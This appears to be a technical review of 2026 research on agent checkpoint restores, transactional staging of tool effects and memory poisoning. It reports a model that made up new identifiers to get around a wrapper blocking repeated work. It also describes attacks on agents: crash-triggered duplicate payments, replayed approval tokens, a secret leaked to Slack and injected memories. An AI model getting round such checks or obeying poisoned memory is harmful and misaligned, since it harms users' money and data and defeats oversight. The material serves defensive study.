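Crab and DeltaBox aim to restore a sandbox exactly. Even an exact restore can cause harm, because it returns the agent to a point before its latest actions without undoing their effects on outside services. *ACRFence*, a short paper from March 2026, describes how an agent can then pay the same person twice or reuse a single-use approval. Both can happen despite protections that work well for ordinary software.

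### Two transfers with two reference numbers

In the paper's main example, a user asks an agent to transfer $500 to Bob. The framework saves a checkpoint. The agent then generates a random reference number and sends the request, and the bank pays. The agent asks a receipt service that Bob controls to confirm the payment. The service returns a malformed response that crashes the agent. The framework automatically restores the checkpoint, and the agent, which now has no record of the transfer, makes it again.

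| | First attempt | After the restore |
|---|---|---|
| Transfers in the agent's history | None | None |
| Request | $500 to Bob, reference A | $500 to Bob, reference B |
| Bank's check for duplicates | A is new | B is new |
| Total paid to Bob | $500 | $1,000 |

The bank checks for duplicates by using the reference as an idempotency key, so it would not pay again under reference A. But reference B is new, so the bank processes a second payment. Bob can cause another crash and receive another $500. An auditor would find it hard to spot the fraud in the bank's records, because each transfer has its own reference and looks legitimate by itself.

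A faulty receipt service could cause the same loss by accident. *Safe to Resume?* demonstrated a similar attack on LangGraph, in which one approved invoice led to two payments. There, the payment request had no stable key at all, so the payment service had nothing to compare.

### Why the second request differs

Idempotency keys work only if the retry carries the same key as the original request. According to *ACRFence*, this is a safe assumption for traditional programs but not for language models, which generate the request anew after a restore. Even at temperature zero, when the model always picks the most likely next token, its text can vary because small rounding differences in the GPUs can change which token is most likely.

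The contrast with traditional programs is less sharp than this suggests, because a program that draws a random reference after the checkpoint will also draw a different one after a restore. But its programmer can find the line that draws the reference and save the result. Any field in a model's request may change, including the wording of a note or even the choice of tool, so saving one value may not be enough.

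*Safe to Resume?* measured how often restored agents diverge by repeating the later steps of its restored benchmark runs three times under the same conditions. In 67.7% of the runs, a repeat differed in a way the researchers classed as relevant to security, a broad category that included any change that could alter the task's outcome. Only 2.3% of the runs left an outside effect that the restored agent had no record of, mainly because few benchmark tasks acted on outside services. An agent that handles payments all day would run into this problem more often.

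### An approval that comes back

The second attack in *ACRFence* needs an insider. An employee asks an agent to delete a customer's data, as the customer has requested under European privacy law. A manager approves, and the agent receives a single-use token as proof and deletes the data. The employee then rewinds the agent to just after the approval, so it has the token again but no memory of using it, and tells it to delete another customer's data.

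If the server checks only the token's digital signature, the second deletion goes through, but a server that keeps a record of used tokens refuses it. Including the customer's name in the signed token would also protect the second customer, if the server compared the name with the request. The name would not stop an agent from paying the same supplier twice with one approval, so payments also need a record of used tokens.

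That record must also survive rollbacks of the server itself. *ACRFence* cites a user's report about Vault, HashiCorp's program for storing secrets. A single-use token used to create a backup of Vault's database reappeared when the backup was restored, and nobody could revoke it.

An approval can also apply to the wrong target even when the request stays the same. In another attack from *Safe to Resume?*, the coding agent Cline had permission to set up email forwarding on a test mailbox. It did so, then selected a real mailbox for a read-only check. A malicious tool caused an error, and the user restored Cline's task history to the point before the forwarding step. Cline repeated the step, but the mail service applied it to the currently selected mailbox, which was still the real one, and began forwarding real email. Requiring a mailbox identifier in every call, like the handles in the Model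 Context Protocol, would have prevented this.

### Small tests on simulated services

The *ACRFence* experiments used Claude Code with its built-in checkpoints and Qwen3-32B, a fairly small open model. The bank, the cloud provider and the approval server were simulations.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Transfer, with a restore | Duplicate payment in 10 of 10 runs |
| Transfer, without a checkpoint | Duplicate payment in 0 of 10 runs |
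| Reused approval, server checks only the signature | Accepted in 2 of 2 attempts |
| Reused approval, server records used tokens | Rejected every time |

These tests confirm that the mechanism works but cannot show how often it would cause losses in practice. Two random references almost never match, so a duplicate was nearly certain once the restored model continued with the payment. Similarly, a server that checks only signatures will accept a valid token repeatedly. The simulated bank recognised duplicates only by their references. A bank that also checked for a second payment of the same amount to the same payee might have caught them.

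A stronger model might avoid the second payment by checking recent transfers first. In Li's tests, the best models usually checked before repeating a request that had timed out, but they could see the timeout error in their conversation. A restored agent sees the payment as approved but not yet made, so it has less reason to check.

### Reports from 12 frameworks

*ACRFence* also surveys 12 agent frameworks and finds reports of repeated or inconsistent tool effects in all of them, though the reports describe several different problems. It concludes that none of the frameworks guarantees that a tool call takes effect exactly once.

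| Problem | Frameworks |
|---|---|
| Resuming or undoing leaves tools or state inconsistent | LangGraph, Google ADK, Cursor |
| Work or tool calls repeat during operation | CrewAI, AutoGen, OpenAI Agents, Claude Code, OpenHands, Vercel AI, LiveKit |
| Outside messages or retries trigger an action again | OpenClaw, n8n |

Most of the evidence comes from issues filed by users, and many do not involve a restore. For example, Claude Code users reported that a tool ran again after they had approved it. The survey therefore shows that repeated actions are a common complaint, but it does not show that all 12 frameworks are open to the attack on the bank. Some entries have better support. A LangGraph maintainer confirmed that steps can run again and called this hard to fix, Google warns in its documentation that rewinding cannot undo outside effects, and OpenClaw issued a security advisory.

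Issue reports can also go out of date. Khan tested five LangGraph releases and found two reported faults in all of them. Two other faults affected only a few releases and were fixed in the latest one.

### Replaying the answer or starting a new branch

The paper's proposed remedy, also called ACRFence, is a proxy between the agent and its tools. It would log every irreversible call, along with its arguments and the branch of the task it belonged to. After a restore, a second language model would compare each new call with the log. The model would have to separate details that normally vary, such as reference numbers and times, from those that show the call's purpose, such as the amount and the recipient.

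| New call after the restore | Model's judgement | What the proxy does |
|---|---|---|
| $500 to Bob, new reference | Same as before | Returns the bank's earlier answer without paying |
| $500 to Carol | Different purpose | Blocks the call until someone or something explicitly starts a new branch |
| Second deletion with the used approval | Reused credential | Warns the agent before it tries |

This would let users try something else, which is a legitimate reason to restore an agent. Starting a new branch would not recover the first $500, but it would make the second payment deliberate.

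*ACRFence* did not implement the proxy, and it acknowledges that the comparing model could make mistakes or be fooled. If the model mistakes a repeated payment for one with a new purpose, the proxy blocks it, and Bob gets paid twice only if the new branch goes ahead. If the model mistakes a genuine second invoice for a repeat, the agent receives the old receipt and reports a payment that never happened.

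The paper does not specify who may start a new branch. This matters because an agent that can do so alone may start one to get around the block. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) reports similar behaviour in a small experiment. The wrapper refused three times to repeat completed work under an old identifier, and each time the model made up a new identifier and continued.

*AgentRewind* is a working system, unlike the proposed proxy. According to Li, it treats outside calls as irreversible and replays their results from its log.

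### Keys that the runtime assigns

A simpler solution is for the runtime to create the idempotency key and save it before the call, as in ordinary crash recovery. The restored agent would have sent reference A again, and the bank would have recognised it. The runtime has to keep the key in the checkpoint or somewhere that rollbacks do not affect.

Models are less reliable at keeping track of keys themselves, though how much less depends on the model and the context it has. In Li's tests, recent models rarely changed a key when they retried, but they still had their earlier conversation. By contrast, Trofimov and Novikov cite the study *When to Cross the Rubicon*, which found new keys in 29 of 66 recoveries.

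Trofimov and Novikov's own experiment used the small model gpt-oss-20b and 17 tasks in which the agent's code had failed after completing some of its actions. The model did further harm in 6 tasks without a wrapper, in 5 with a wrapper that recognised repeated identifiers, and in 7 with a wrapper that also blocked calls that bypassed it. These differences are too small to show any effect. The wrapper could recognise a reused identifier, but the model kept assigning new ones to the same operation.

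The runtime could instead calculate the key from the request. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) uses this formula:

$$k = \mathrm{hash}(\text{agent},\ \text{action type},\ \text{payload},\ \text{time bucket})$$

The payload is the content of the request, and the time bucket is the period in which the agent sends it. The formula gives a repeated request the same key if the content and the period are both unchanged. If the restored model rewords a note, or the next period has begun, the key changes.

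Suppose an agent repeats a $500 transfer to Bob with a reworded note. In a separate case, Bob is owed a second $500 within the same period, and the agent sends a request identical to the first.

| Source of the key | Accidental repeat, reworded | Genuine second payment |
|---|---|---|
| Model makes up a new one | Pays twice | Pays correctly |
| Calculated from the whole request and the period | Pays twice | Wrongly suppressed |
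| Calculated from payee, amount and period | Prevented | Wrongly suppressed |
| Runtime assigns one per invoice | Prevented | Pays correctly |

The last row assumes that each payment has its own invoice and that the bank honours the key. Li's simulated billing service follows Stripe's rules. When a request reuses a key, the service returns the original result if the details match and rejects the request if they differ. A reworded request might therefore produce an error, but not a second payment.

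Trofimov and Novikov used recorded runs from AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, to estimate how well keys calculated from content would work. They examined cases in which an agent's code changed something and then failed, and the agent wrote new code to continue. This required no rollback. They estimate that about a quarter of these recoveries did harm that remained at the end of the run. Two thirds of the harmful recoveries repeated an action, and the rest deleted user data or took a wrong new action, such as ordering the wrong product.

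The keys would have matched every harmful action in 14 to 18 of the 30 harmful recoveries, depending on how strictly they compared requests. But they would also have matched necessary actions in 30 cases. For instance, an agent that has emptied a shopping cart may need to add the same product again. Keys also cannot stop a wrong action the first time an agent takes it. The rate of harm may not apply to current models, because only 9 of the 200 sampled cases used models from 2026 and more than half of the confirmed cases came from one small model.

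Preventing a duplicate also does not show whether the agent's first attempt succeeded. In the experiments of *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (2026), the runtime recorded each intended action before sending it and queried the outside service about it after a failure. Removing only this query left uncertain outcomes unresolved, and removing the records left some effects that the runtime could no longer trace. A runtime could also hold the payment back until it has checked the whole task, as a system called Cordon does.

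### DART: rolling back part of a task

A rollback can also invalidate later work without repeating anything. *DART* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that finds a meeting time in one step, sends invitations in the next, and then discovers that the first step used an outdated calendar. If the runtime rolls back only the first step, the assistant may choose another time while everyone still has an invitation for the old one.

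Their system, DART, first identifies which part of the task failed. It then looks for a checkpoint within that part that meets two main conditions. Restoring it must not undo results that later, completed steps have used, and must not go back past an effect the developers have marked as irreversible. If DART finds no suitable checkpoint, it blocks the partial rollback and reruns the whole task.

The researchers tested DART on navigation, scheduling and diagnosis tasks into which they had introduced failures. When completed work restricted the rollback, DART succeeded in all the main tests, while returning to the start of the failed part always failed. In the scheduling cases, DART typically repeated one action and recovered in 1.1 seconds, while rerunning the task repeated 29 actions and took 35 seconds.

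They also built a comparison system on LangGraph's checkpoints. It failed in all the restricted scheduling cases but succeeded in the restricted navigation cases, so ordinary checkpoints are sometimes enough.

Across five kinds of task, DART allowed 35 partial rollbacks and blocked 12. The researchers audited these decisions against their own criteria and found no unsafe rollbacks and no unnecessary blocks. With only 35 allowed rollbacks, the true rate of unsafe ones could still be as high as about 8%. People had to review each task's boundaries and dependencies in advance.

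*DART* proves that, in tasks of this kind, a runtime that allows every technically possible partial rollback will sometimes produce an invalid result. It also describes rerunning the whole task as always safe, but rerunning the transfer to Bob pays him again unless the rerun uses the original reference.

### Checking a restore before it happens

In August 2026 Zheng and colleagues, two of whom had worked on ACRFence, published a more general method for checking whether a runtime can safely save a checkpoint, restore it, split a task into branches or merge the branches.

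The runtime keeps a record that the agent cannot change. In the school laptop example, when the restored agent asks for approval again, the runtime matches the request to the recorded action and returns the earlier approval. The record also includes the first payment, so the runtime will not authorise a purchase from a second supplier under a rule that permits only one purchase.

Before making a change, the checker lists every way the task could finish and discards those that break a rule. It then removes any sequence of actions that could leave a required outcome without a safe way to finish. Removing one sequence can make another unsafe, so it repeats this step until it finds no more to remove.

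For example, suppose a company wants a single workflow to allow both normal and emergency software releases. A normal release needs approval before deployment, while in an emergency the company deploys the release first and reports it afterwards. The rules forbid approval after deployment. Each plan is safe by itself, but the checker rejects the combination in two rounds.

| Round | Sequence removed | Reason |
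|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deploy, then report | Deploying first leaves the normal plan with no permitted way to finish |
| 2 | Approve, then deploy | The emergency plan now has no remaining sequence |

Zheng and colleagues prove that their checker accepts a change exactly when some set of runtime rules could carry it out safely. The checker then returns the most permissive such set, or a proof that none exists. They also prove that an exact checker needs four kinds of information: the task's structure and required results, which calls refer to the same action, what the runtime has already authorised, and which rules apply to calls in progress during the change. If any one is missing, the checker can't distinguish some situations that need different answers.

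Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, verified the core of the method for finite tasks. The researchers proved the more general results by hand. All 19 tests passed, but they used small constructed tasks and no live agents. The method's checker took at most 53 milliseconds on accepted tasks with up to 128 possible results. It can slow down sharply when many actions may happen in any order, since six independent actions have 720 possible orders and ten have about 3.6 million.

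The checker also needs rules, set in advance, for which requests count as the same action. For the transfer to Bob, the runtime's rules would have to ignore the reference number. ACRFence would instead have a model make that judgement after the restore. The proofs also depend on every tool call going through the runtime, so they would not cover an agent that contacts a provider directly with a stray token, as the PocketOS agent did.

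## Cordon: holding back effects until the whole task is checked

The ACRFence proxy would check an agent's calls one at a time. A runtime can also hold back, or *stage*, messages, payments and file changes until it has checked the whole task that produced them. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, June 2026) describes a research prototype that stages an agent's work and accepts or rejects it as a unit.

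### A leak made of reasonable calls

In the main example, an agent investigates an outage. It reads the application's logs, which contain a secret API key. It then summarises the failures, writes a note on how to fix them, and posts a message for the on-call engineers in a Slack channel. Each call is reasonable, because an investigator has to read the logs and the engineers expect a message. But if the summary contains the key, everyone in the channel receives it.

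A check on each call can easily miss this. Nothing has leaked when the agent reads the logs, and when it posts the message, the checker has the text but no record of where it came from. A filter that searches outgoing text for keys would catch an exact copy, but might miss a key that the agent had encoded or split in two. More generally, Chen and colleagues state that if a harmful run and a harmless run look identical to a checker, it can't reliably decide which to allow.

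### From the first call to the commit

Cordon treats the task as a *transaction*, a database term for a group of changes that take effect together or not at all. It intercepts tool calls as the harness sends them. File changes go to a *shadow copy* of the workspace, which looks to the agent like the real one. Messages and other external effects go to an *outbox*. Cordon also gives every result an identifier and records in a graph which later results and actions it influenced.

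| Agent's action | Shadow copy | Outbox | Added to the graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the logs | Unchanged | Empty | The log, marked as containing a secret |
| Summarises the failures | Unchanged | Empty | Log → summary |
| Writes the note | The note | Empty | Summary → note |
| Posts to Slack | The note | The message | Summary → message |

Cordon then decides whether to *commit* the transaction, which means moving the file changes into the real workspace and releasing the messages. It may do so only under this condition:

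$$\mathrm{commit}(T) \Rightarrow \mathrm{valid}(T, C_t) \land \mathrm{staged}(E) \land \mathrm{recoverable}(W, D)$$

$T$ is the transaction, and $C_t$ combines the user's current request, the agent's permissions and the system's policy at the time of the check. A permission the agent had at the start therefore doesn't count if the agent has since lost it. $E$ is the set of external effects, which must all still be in the outbox, because a check made after a message is sent could detect a leak but not prevent it. $W$ and $D$ are the local writes and deletions, which Cordon must still be able to reverse.

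Nine rules determine whether the transaction is valid. One forbids any path in the graph from a secret to a destination that isn't authorized to receive it. In the example, such a path runs from the log through the summary to Slack, so validation fails. Cordon cancels the message and discards the note, even though the note may have been useful. A person can approve an action that Cordon holds for review, but the approval is temporary and covers only that action with that content and destination.

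Cordon still loses control of a message once it releases it. If the machine crashes during the release, Cordon resends the message only if it has evidence that the first attempt failed. If the crash interrupts a command, Cordon may ask a person to review the transaction. *Mnemosyne* (2026), a paper from the following month, uses a similar arrangement in which the model proposes actions, fixed rules admit them, and an outbox releases external effects after the commit.

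### The 45 risky workflows

Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 workflows, each of which led the agent to break a rule. The workflows covered five risks: writing to sensitive files, writing to them through a command, sending out a secret, using a command to send out data derived from a secret, and deleting many files at once.

| Protection | Stopped before taking effect | Detected only afterwards | Missed |
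|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 45 |
| Existing kinds of defence, adapted | 14 | 5 | 26 |
| Cordon | 45 | 0 | 0 |

The middle row combines the results for nine kinds of defence, such as prompt guards, sandbox policies and output filters. The experiment tested each one on only five of the workflows. Running several of these defences together might have stopped more than 14, but the experiment did not test combinations.

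The researchers themselves wrote the workflows, using patterns from existing benchmarks, and the adapted versions of the competing defences. The five risks closely match the rules that Cordon enforces. The perfect score is therefore good evidence that Cordon applies its rules, but weak evidence about how many real failures those rules cover. The researchers did not test Cordon against an attacker who knew how it worked and tried to evade it.

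Some of the successes may not have needed the influence graph. In one case, a routine-looking helper command added data to an SSH configuration file, which controls remote logins. In another, a cleanup command deleted more files than the policy allowed. Each problem was visible in the file changes that a single command made to the shadow copy. Chen and colleagues did not test a version of Cordon without the graph, so it is unclear how many of the 45 cases depended on it.

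### Time, tokens and rollback

Chen and colleagues found that tasks took 24.6 to 27.9% less time with Cordon than without it, excluding time spent waiting for approvals. The times in the table include those waits.

| Response to approval requests | Mean time per task | Model calls, all tasks | Tokens, all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without Cordon | 25.55 s | 162 | 1.89 million |
| Approve all | 31.35 s | 119 | 1.36 million |
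| Reject | 23.64 s | 125 | 1.42 million |
| Mixed | 31.12 s | 127 | 1.45 million |

The researchers attribute the savings mainly to Cordon stopping risky runs before the agent carried out the remaining steps. Harmless tasks would not benefit in this way, and the researchers report no timings for them. The figures also imply that an approval took only 12 or 13 seconds on average, but a person busy with other work would take longer.

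The researchers scripted five failures for the rollback tests, without a language model, and ran each three times. Cordon took a median of 4.17 milliseconds to roll back, left no unwanted changes, and passed all 15 checks that the task could resume. Git's restore command left a median of 73 differences and passed none of the checks. A more thorough Git reset, which also removed untracked files, passed 12 but did not repair changed file permissions. Cordon does more of its work before a failure, and it took 179 milliseconds to run the whole sequence of failed step, rollback and check, compared with 100 to 111 for the Git methods. Its shadow copy holds files but not running programs, which Crab and DeltaBox can save.

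### Tracing influence through a model

Cordon's protection against leaks depends on the influence graph being accurate. A runtime can detect that a command read a file, but not which parts of the prompt a model used to write a message. Chen and colleagues intend the graph to cover summaries and encoded data, but they do not explain in detail how Cordon identifies such links in the model's text. They also do not measure the graph's accuracy separately.

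The cautious solution is to assume that everything in the prompt influenced everything the model wrote afterwards. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, Nvidia and several universities, explains that it is hard to tell which inputs influenced an output because models mix them all. But under this assumption, even the message "the database is working again" counts as derived from a secret once the agent has read the log.

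*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the resulting false alarms. FIDES, an earlier tracking system, flags an agent that reads a web page and then writes a report, even if nothing sensitive from the page reaches the report. The paper's system, NeuroTaint, compares the meaning of the page and the report. If it finds no match, it replaces the suspect text with neutral text and tests whether the agent would still make the same call. This can reveal an instruction that changed the agent's decision without leaving any words in the output.

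On 400 scenarios that Cai and colleagues built, NeuroTaint found 93.5% of the real influences, and 92.1% of the influences it reported were real. It analyses the log after a run has finished, so in its present form it cannot hold back a message.

*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) describes a system that checks each message before sending it. The system first uses cautious tracking to list every protected record that might have influenced the message. A separate language model then compares the message with those records. In the outage example, such a check could allow a summary that does not reveal the key, but it would rely on the model's judgement, which can be wrong.

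### False alarms on harmless tasks

Chen and colleagues also ran Cordon on parts of two ordinary benchmarks. The success rate rose from 87.5% to 90.0% on τ-bench, which simulates customer service, and stayed at 100% on Terminal-Bench. The researchers treat the rise as normal variation, but Cordon evidently did not prevent the agent from finishing these tasks.

These scores do not measure how often Cordon held back a harmless action or asked for an unnecessary approval, since a task can succeed even if someone has to approve several harmless actions. People who get many such requests may start approving them without reading them, and would then also approve the leak.

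Checking once per task has one advantage here. If a checker wrongly flags a harmless call with probability $p$, and its errors are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm in $n$ calls is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

*AgentPolicyForge* (2026) uses this formula to explain false alarms in a benchmark whose runs average about 15 calls. With a 1% false alarm rate per call, 14% of harmless runs of that length would have at least one false alarm, and with a 5% rate, 54% would. A single check avoids this accumulation, but it covers a longer history, so more of what it examines could look suspicious. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study in which formal monitors of recorded runs raised alarms on 29.3% of the harmless runs.

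### Replies that never come and data that changes

Some tasks can't proceed without a real reply. For example, an agent may need a price from a supplier before placing an order, but the supplier can't answer a question that is still in the outbox. The agent could send the question in a separate transaction, but Cordon would then have to approve it without checking the order that follows.

A staged message can also become outdated. An alert that the database is down is misleading if Cordon releases it after the database has recovered. The longer a task runs or waits for approval, the more likely this becomes.

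Other programs may also change the data that the agent used. Zheng, Long and colleagues give the example of an agent that is about to publish a data snapshot that has passed its checks when another program updates the snapshot's record. The update might be a routine audit entry, or it might record that the snapshot has now failed a check. Either update raises the record's version number from 17 to 18, but only the failed check makes publication unsafe.

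The researchers compared three ways of checking for such changes in a Postgres database.

| What blocks the agent's write | Harmless changes that caused a block |
|---|---|
| Any change to the system's state | 100% |
| A new version of the record the agent read | 80% |
| A change that breaks a listed safety condition | 0% |

All three methods prevented every unsafe write in the main tests. But the third missed all five hazards that the researchers created outside the listed conditions. A developer therefore has to choose between frequent needless blocks and a list that may be incomplete.

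The database has to test the condition as part of the write. In tests that forced a change between a separate check and the write, 45.5% of the writes were unsafe, the same as with no check. The runtime also has to store the version number. When the number came from the model instead, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe writes, because some of the small models tested often wrote a different number, which could happen to match the changed record.

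Cordon locks the affected files while it moves changes into the real workspace, and it checks that the staged files still match its list of planned changes. The published tests do not cover other people or programs editing the same files during a task.

*Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that a correctly approved action can have unexpected effects, such as a database update that also leaves behind a notification nobody approved. The paper's system, EffectMatch, compares the lasting changes with the approved ones before committing them. In tests on 206 business tasks, it let every correct run finish and blocked every incorrect commit. It can check only changes inside the environment it controls, and it depends on the application having approved the right outcome.

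### Atomix: different rules for bookings and emails

*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that holds back only some external effects. In the paper's example, an agent reserves a flight, a hotel and a car, then emails a confirmation.

| Kind of effect | Example | During the task | If the task fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Hotel reservation | Happens immediately | Atomix cancels it |
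| Easy to delay | Local file change | Waits | Atomix discards it |
| Irreversible | Email | Waits, and the agent hears that it is queued | Atomix discards it |

The agent gets the hotel's real confirmation and can use it in later steps, which solves part of the reply problem. But the hotel sees a reservation that may be cancelled, and the user may have to pay a cancellation fee. Atomix cancels reservations in reverse order, undoing a later step before the step it depended on.

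Before committing a task, Atomix waits for earlier tasks that use the same resources to finish. It restarts a task if another task has changed something the first one had already read. It detects these changes with version counters that increase when Atomix commits a write, so it would presumably miss an edit that a colleague made outside Atomix.

The researchers tested whether tasks that should have failed still sent emails. They ran 500 trials for each method, with five causes of failure, such as a tool error or a timeout.

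| Method | Emails sent in error |
|---|---|
| No transaction | 500 |
| Compensation after the fact | 400 |
| Restoring a checkpoint and repeating the steps | 200 |
| Atomix | 0 |
| Atomix, with email labelled as the wrong kind of effect | 300 |

All the methods compared still sent every email that should have gone out. Two other methods that held the email back also made no errors, so the result supports staging in general more than Atomix in particular. Atomix's advantage over those two was convenience, since it needed 17 lines of code per tool, compared with 30 and 50. The last row shows that one wrong label from a developer can remove most of the protection.

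Staging did not clearly help agents finish more tasks. When the researchers made 30% of tool calls fail on τ-bench, agents completed 57% of tasks cleanly with Atomix and 53% with checkpoints, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Atomix does not check the content of a message unless the developer adds such a check, so in the outage example it would release the Slack message once the task succeeded. Cordon does check content, but neither system can guarantee that two external effects will both succeed or both fail. If a task ends with a payment and an email, the payment may go through and the email may fail. Atomix then records which one succeeded and alerts the operator. *Beyond Memory* (2026) states that no protocol on the agent's side can combine an irreversible action with a change on an unrelated remote system into one all-or-nothing step.

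### SagaLLM and GoEX: act first, repair later

Chang and Geng (2025), in *SagaLLM*, rely on compensation instead of staging. They use the *saga*, a database design from 1987 in which every step takes effect immediately and has a matching action to offset it. Their example trip has five bookings: a flight to Berlin, a hotel there, a train to Cologne, a second hotel and a flight home. If the flight home is unavailable, the sequence is

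$$T_1,\ T_2,\ T_3,\ T_4,\ C_4,\ C_3,\ C_2,\ C_1$$

where $T_1$ to $T_4$ are the first four bookings and $C_4$ to $C_1$ are their cancellations. SagaLLM stores the booking numbers, prices and cancellation terms outside the model's context, so it can cancel even if the model has lost track of earlier steps. It then plans the affected part of the trip again.

The traveller may lose money even if every cancellation works, and a cancellation can also fail. *Authority at Commit Time* (2026) points out that a compensation is itself a new action, which the agent's current permissions may not allow. For example, an agent could not cancel a hotel booking if its access to the hotel account had expired after it booked.

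Chang and Geng's experiments used four planning problems about a family dinner and a wedding, with no real bookings. The models had to adjust schedules after delays. The experiments tested whether a model remembers constraints and past events, and they provide little evidence about how often compensation succeeds.

Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had earlier proposed in *GoEX* that the agent act first and a person then check the result. They argued that people often find it easier to judge an outcome than to read the code that will produce it. Their runtime lets the person undo the action where possible and otherwise limits the damage the agent can do.

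| Action | How GoEX undoes it or limits the damage |
|---|---|
| Changing files | Returns to a version saved in Git, or runs a reverse command |
| Changing a database | Keeps the transaction open until the user confirms, or runs a reverse command |
| Calling a web service | Uses a reverse call from the developer or the model |
| Sending email | Cannot undo it, so the user can give the agent read-only access |

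An open database transaction can be undone reliably, but it can make other users wait. A reverse command avoids the wait, but the model writes it and may get it wrong. GoEX can first try the command on a small mock database, which the model also creates. For web services, GoEX records whether a reverse call worked, so a faulty one should fail only once. Patil and colleagues presented a design and working software but no measurements of how often the undo succeeded.

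Neither approach would repair the leak in the outage example. The runtime could delete the Slack message, but an engineer might already have read it or received it as a notification. The company would have to replace the key, which would limit later misuse but not make the old message secret again. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) treats compensation as weaker than prevention for payments, messages and disclosures. But compensation may be the better choice for a refundable hotel room, because the agent gets a real answer and a mistake costs little.

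### Actions that bypass the outbox

These systems can stage an action, or compensate for it, only if it passes through them. Under Cordon's default settings, the PocketOS agent's direct call to its cloud provider would have failed because the agent would have had no network access. If a tool declares that it needs the network, Cordon lets it connect to listed addresses through a proxy. Chen and colleagues describe how the proxy records this traffic but not how it would hold a request back, so a deletion sent to a permitted provider might take effect immediately.

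*Agent Mesh* (2026) reports similar gaps on a platform that ran agents' work in a copy-on-write layer and refused changes outside permitted folders. This contained file changes, but not package installations, database writes by individual services, programs that ran automatically after a file change, or calls to model providers.

Cordon either blocks tools whose effects it can't identify or records that they crossed its boundary. Blocking leaves the agent with fewer tools, and recording helps an auditor only after the effect has happened.

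## Poisoned memory: when an attack outlasts the session

Cordon checks everything an agent does within one task, but text the agent saves during that task can do harm in a later one. An ordinary prompt injection works only while the attacker's text is in the model's context. In *memory poisoning*, the agent saves that text as a note, a user preference or an example of past work, so it can return in later sessions (here, separate conversations or tasks).

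*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel et al., 2026) describes an email that falsely claims the user wants outgoing invoices forwarded to a certain address. If an agent without memory believes the email, it may leak one invoice, but an agent that saves the claim as a preference may leak every later invoice, long after the email has left its context.

### From a document to a later action

The attack has four stages: the text enters the agent's context, the agent stores it, a later session retrieves it, and the model acts on it. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, describe the middle stages with two equations:

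$$M' = M \cup W(U, M)$$

$$y = G(U',\ R(U', M'))$$

$U$ is the user's request with any attached documents, and $W$ is whatever the system decides to write to its memory $M$. In a later session with a new request $U'$, $R$ selects memories and $G$ generates the response $y$. The attacker controls only a document inside $U$. The attack's chance of success is

$$P(\text{stored}) \times P(\text{retrieved} \mid \text{stored}) \times P(\text{used} \mid \text{retrieved})$$

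so a defence can work at any of these points.

If several people share an agent's memory, the attacker may be one of them. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (2025) presents MINJA, an attack in which a user's queries lead the agent to store misleading records that later affect its answers to other users.

### An experiment with six models

Pulipaka and colleagues assumed an attacker who could not see or edit the assistant's memory of the user and took no part in the later conversation. They inserted text into documents such as news articles, legal filings and code, then asked an assistant to process them. The text was meant to make the assistant remember something false about the user. One language model wrote versions of the text and another criticised the ones that failed, until the researchers had a template that worked with many documents and aims.

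The researchers tested one kind of memory in which the assistant decided what to save, and another in which a separate program monitored the conversation and saved what seemed useful. They used 500 aims about conversation, such as a false preference for a brand, and 200 about actions, such as where to upload files. The table gives storage rates for the first kind of memory. The last two columns show how often a model followed a false memory retrieved for a new request on a related topic. To measure this fairly, the researchers planted the memories for every model.

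| Model | Stored, conversation | Stored, action | Followed, conversation | Followed, action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 97.0% | 42% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 91.5% | 54% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 6.5% | 69% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 67.0% | 83% | 89% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 81.0% | 78% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2% | 88.5% | 85% | 80% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 seldom stored the action memories, often because it explicitly refused, but it followed most of those already in its memory. A model may therefore be less cautious with its own memory than with documents.

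The attack mostly failed when the later request was unrelated. Retrieval rates were 90 to 98% for related requests and 3 to 18% for unrelated ones. When the researchers combined all the stages, the attack succeeded in 41 to 74% of related conversations and 3 to 66% of related action tasks, but in at most 5% of unrelated cases. The separate memory program stored fewer false memories than the assistants did. Storage depended on the surrounding software as well as the model. GPT-5.5 stored fewer false memories when the researchers ran it in setups modelled on Claude's or Gemini's.

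The researchers also tried 25 attacks on the public websites of ChatGPT and Claude, and 24 worked on each site. They chose the 25 from attacks that had already succeeded, so the result confirms that the problem exists in real products but does not show how often new attacks would succeed.

### How poison spreads and fades

Yang and colleagues followed a single piece of attack text through chains of tasks, using GPT-5.6 Luna and five memory systems. With text tuned to each system, the agent carried out the attacker's aim in at least one later session in 30% of runs with Graphiti, the lowest rate, and 71% with A-MEM, the highest.

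An agent that ignores the text at first may still act on it later. With the memory system Mem0, the agent obeyed the text in 10% of runs during the session where the text arrived, but in 40% during a later session. So in at least 30% of runs, the agent obeyed later even though a check of the first session's actions would have found nothing wrong.

Poison can also spread within the memory. If an agent follows a false preference and then saves a record of its work, the new record may repeat the preference. Later sessions can retrieve either entry, and an agent that sees both may mistake the preference for an established practice.

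Graphiti stored the text in every run but retrieved it in only 31% of later sessions. In one run the researchers inspected, its search returned short facts but not the stored text. The attack's effect also faded over dozens of sessions in four of the five systems. In Letta, which keeps some memories permanently in context, it stayed at about 15% of tasks.

Adding about 50 harmless conversations to the memory first made the attack less effective. The agent then followed the poison in at most 5.3% of later tasks, and never with Letta. With Memora, however, the attack still succeeded in at least one later task in 45% of runs.

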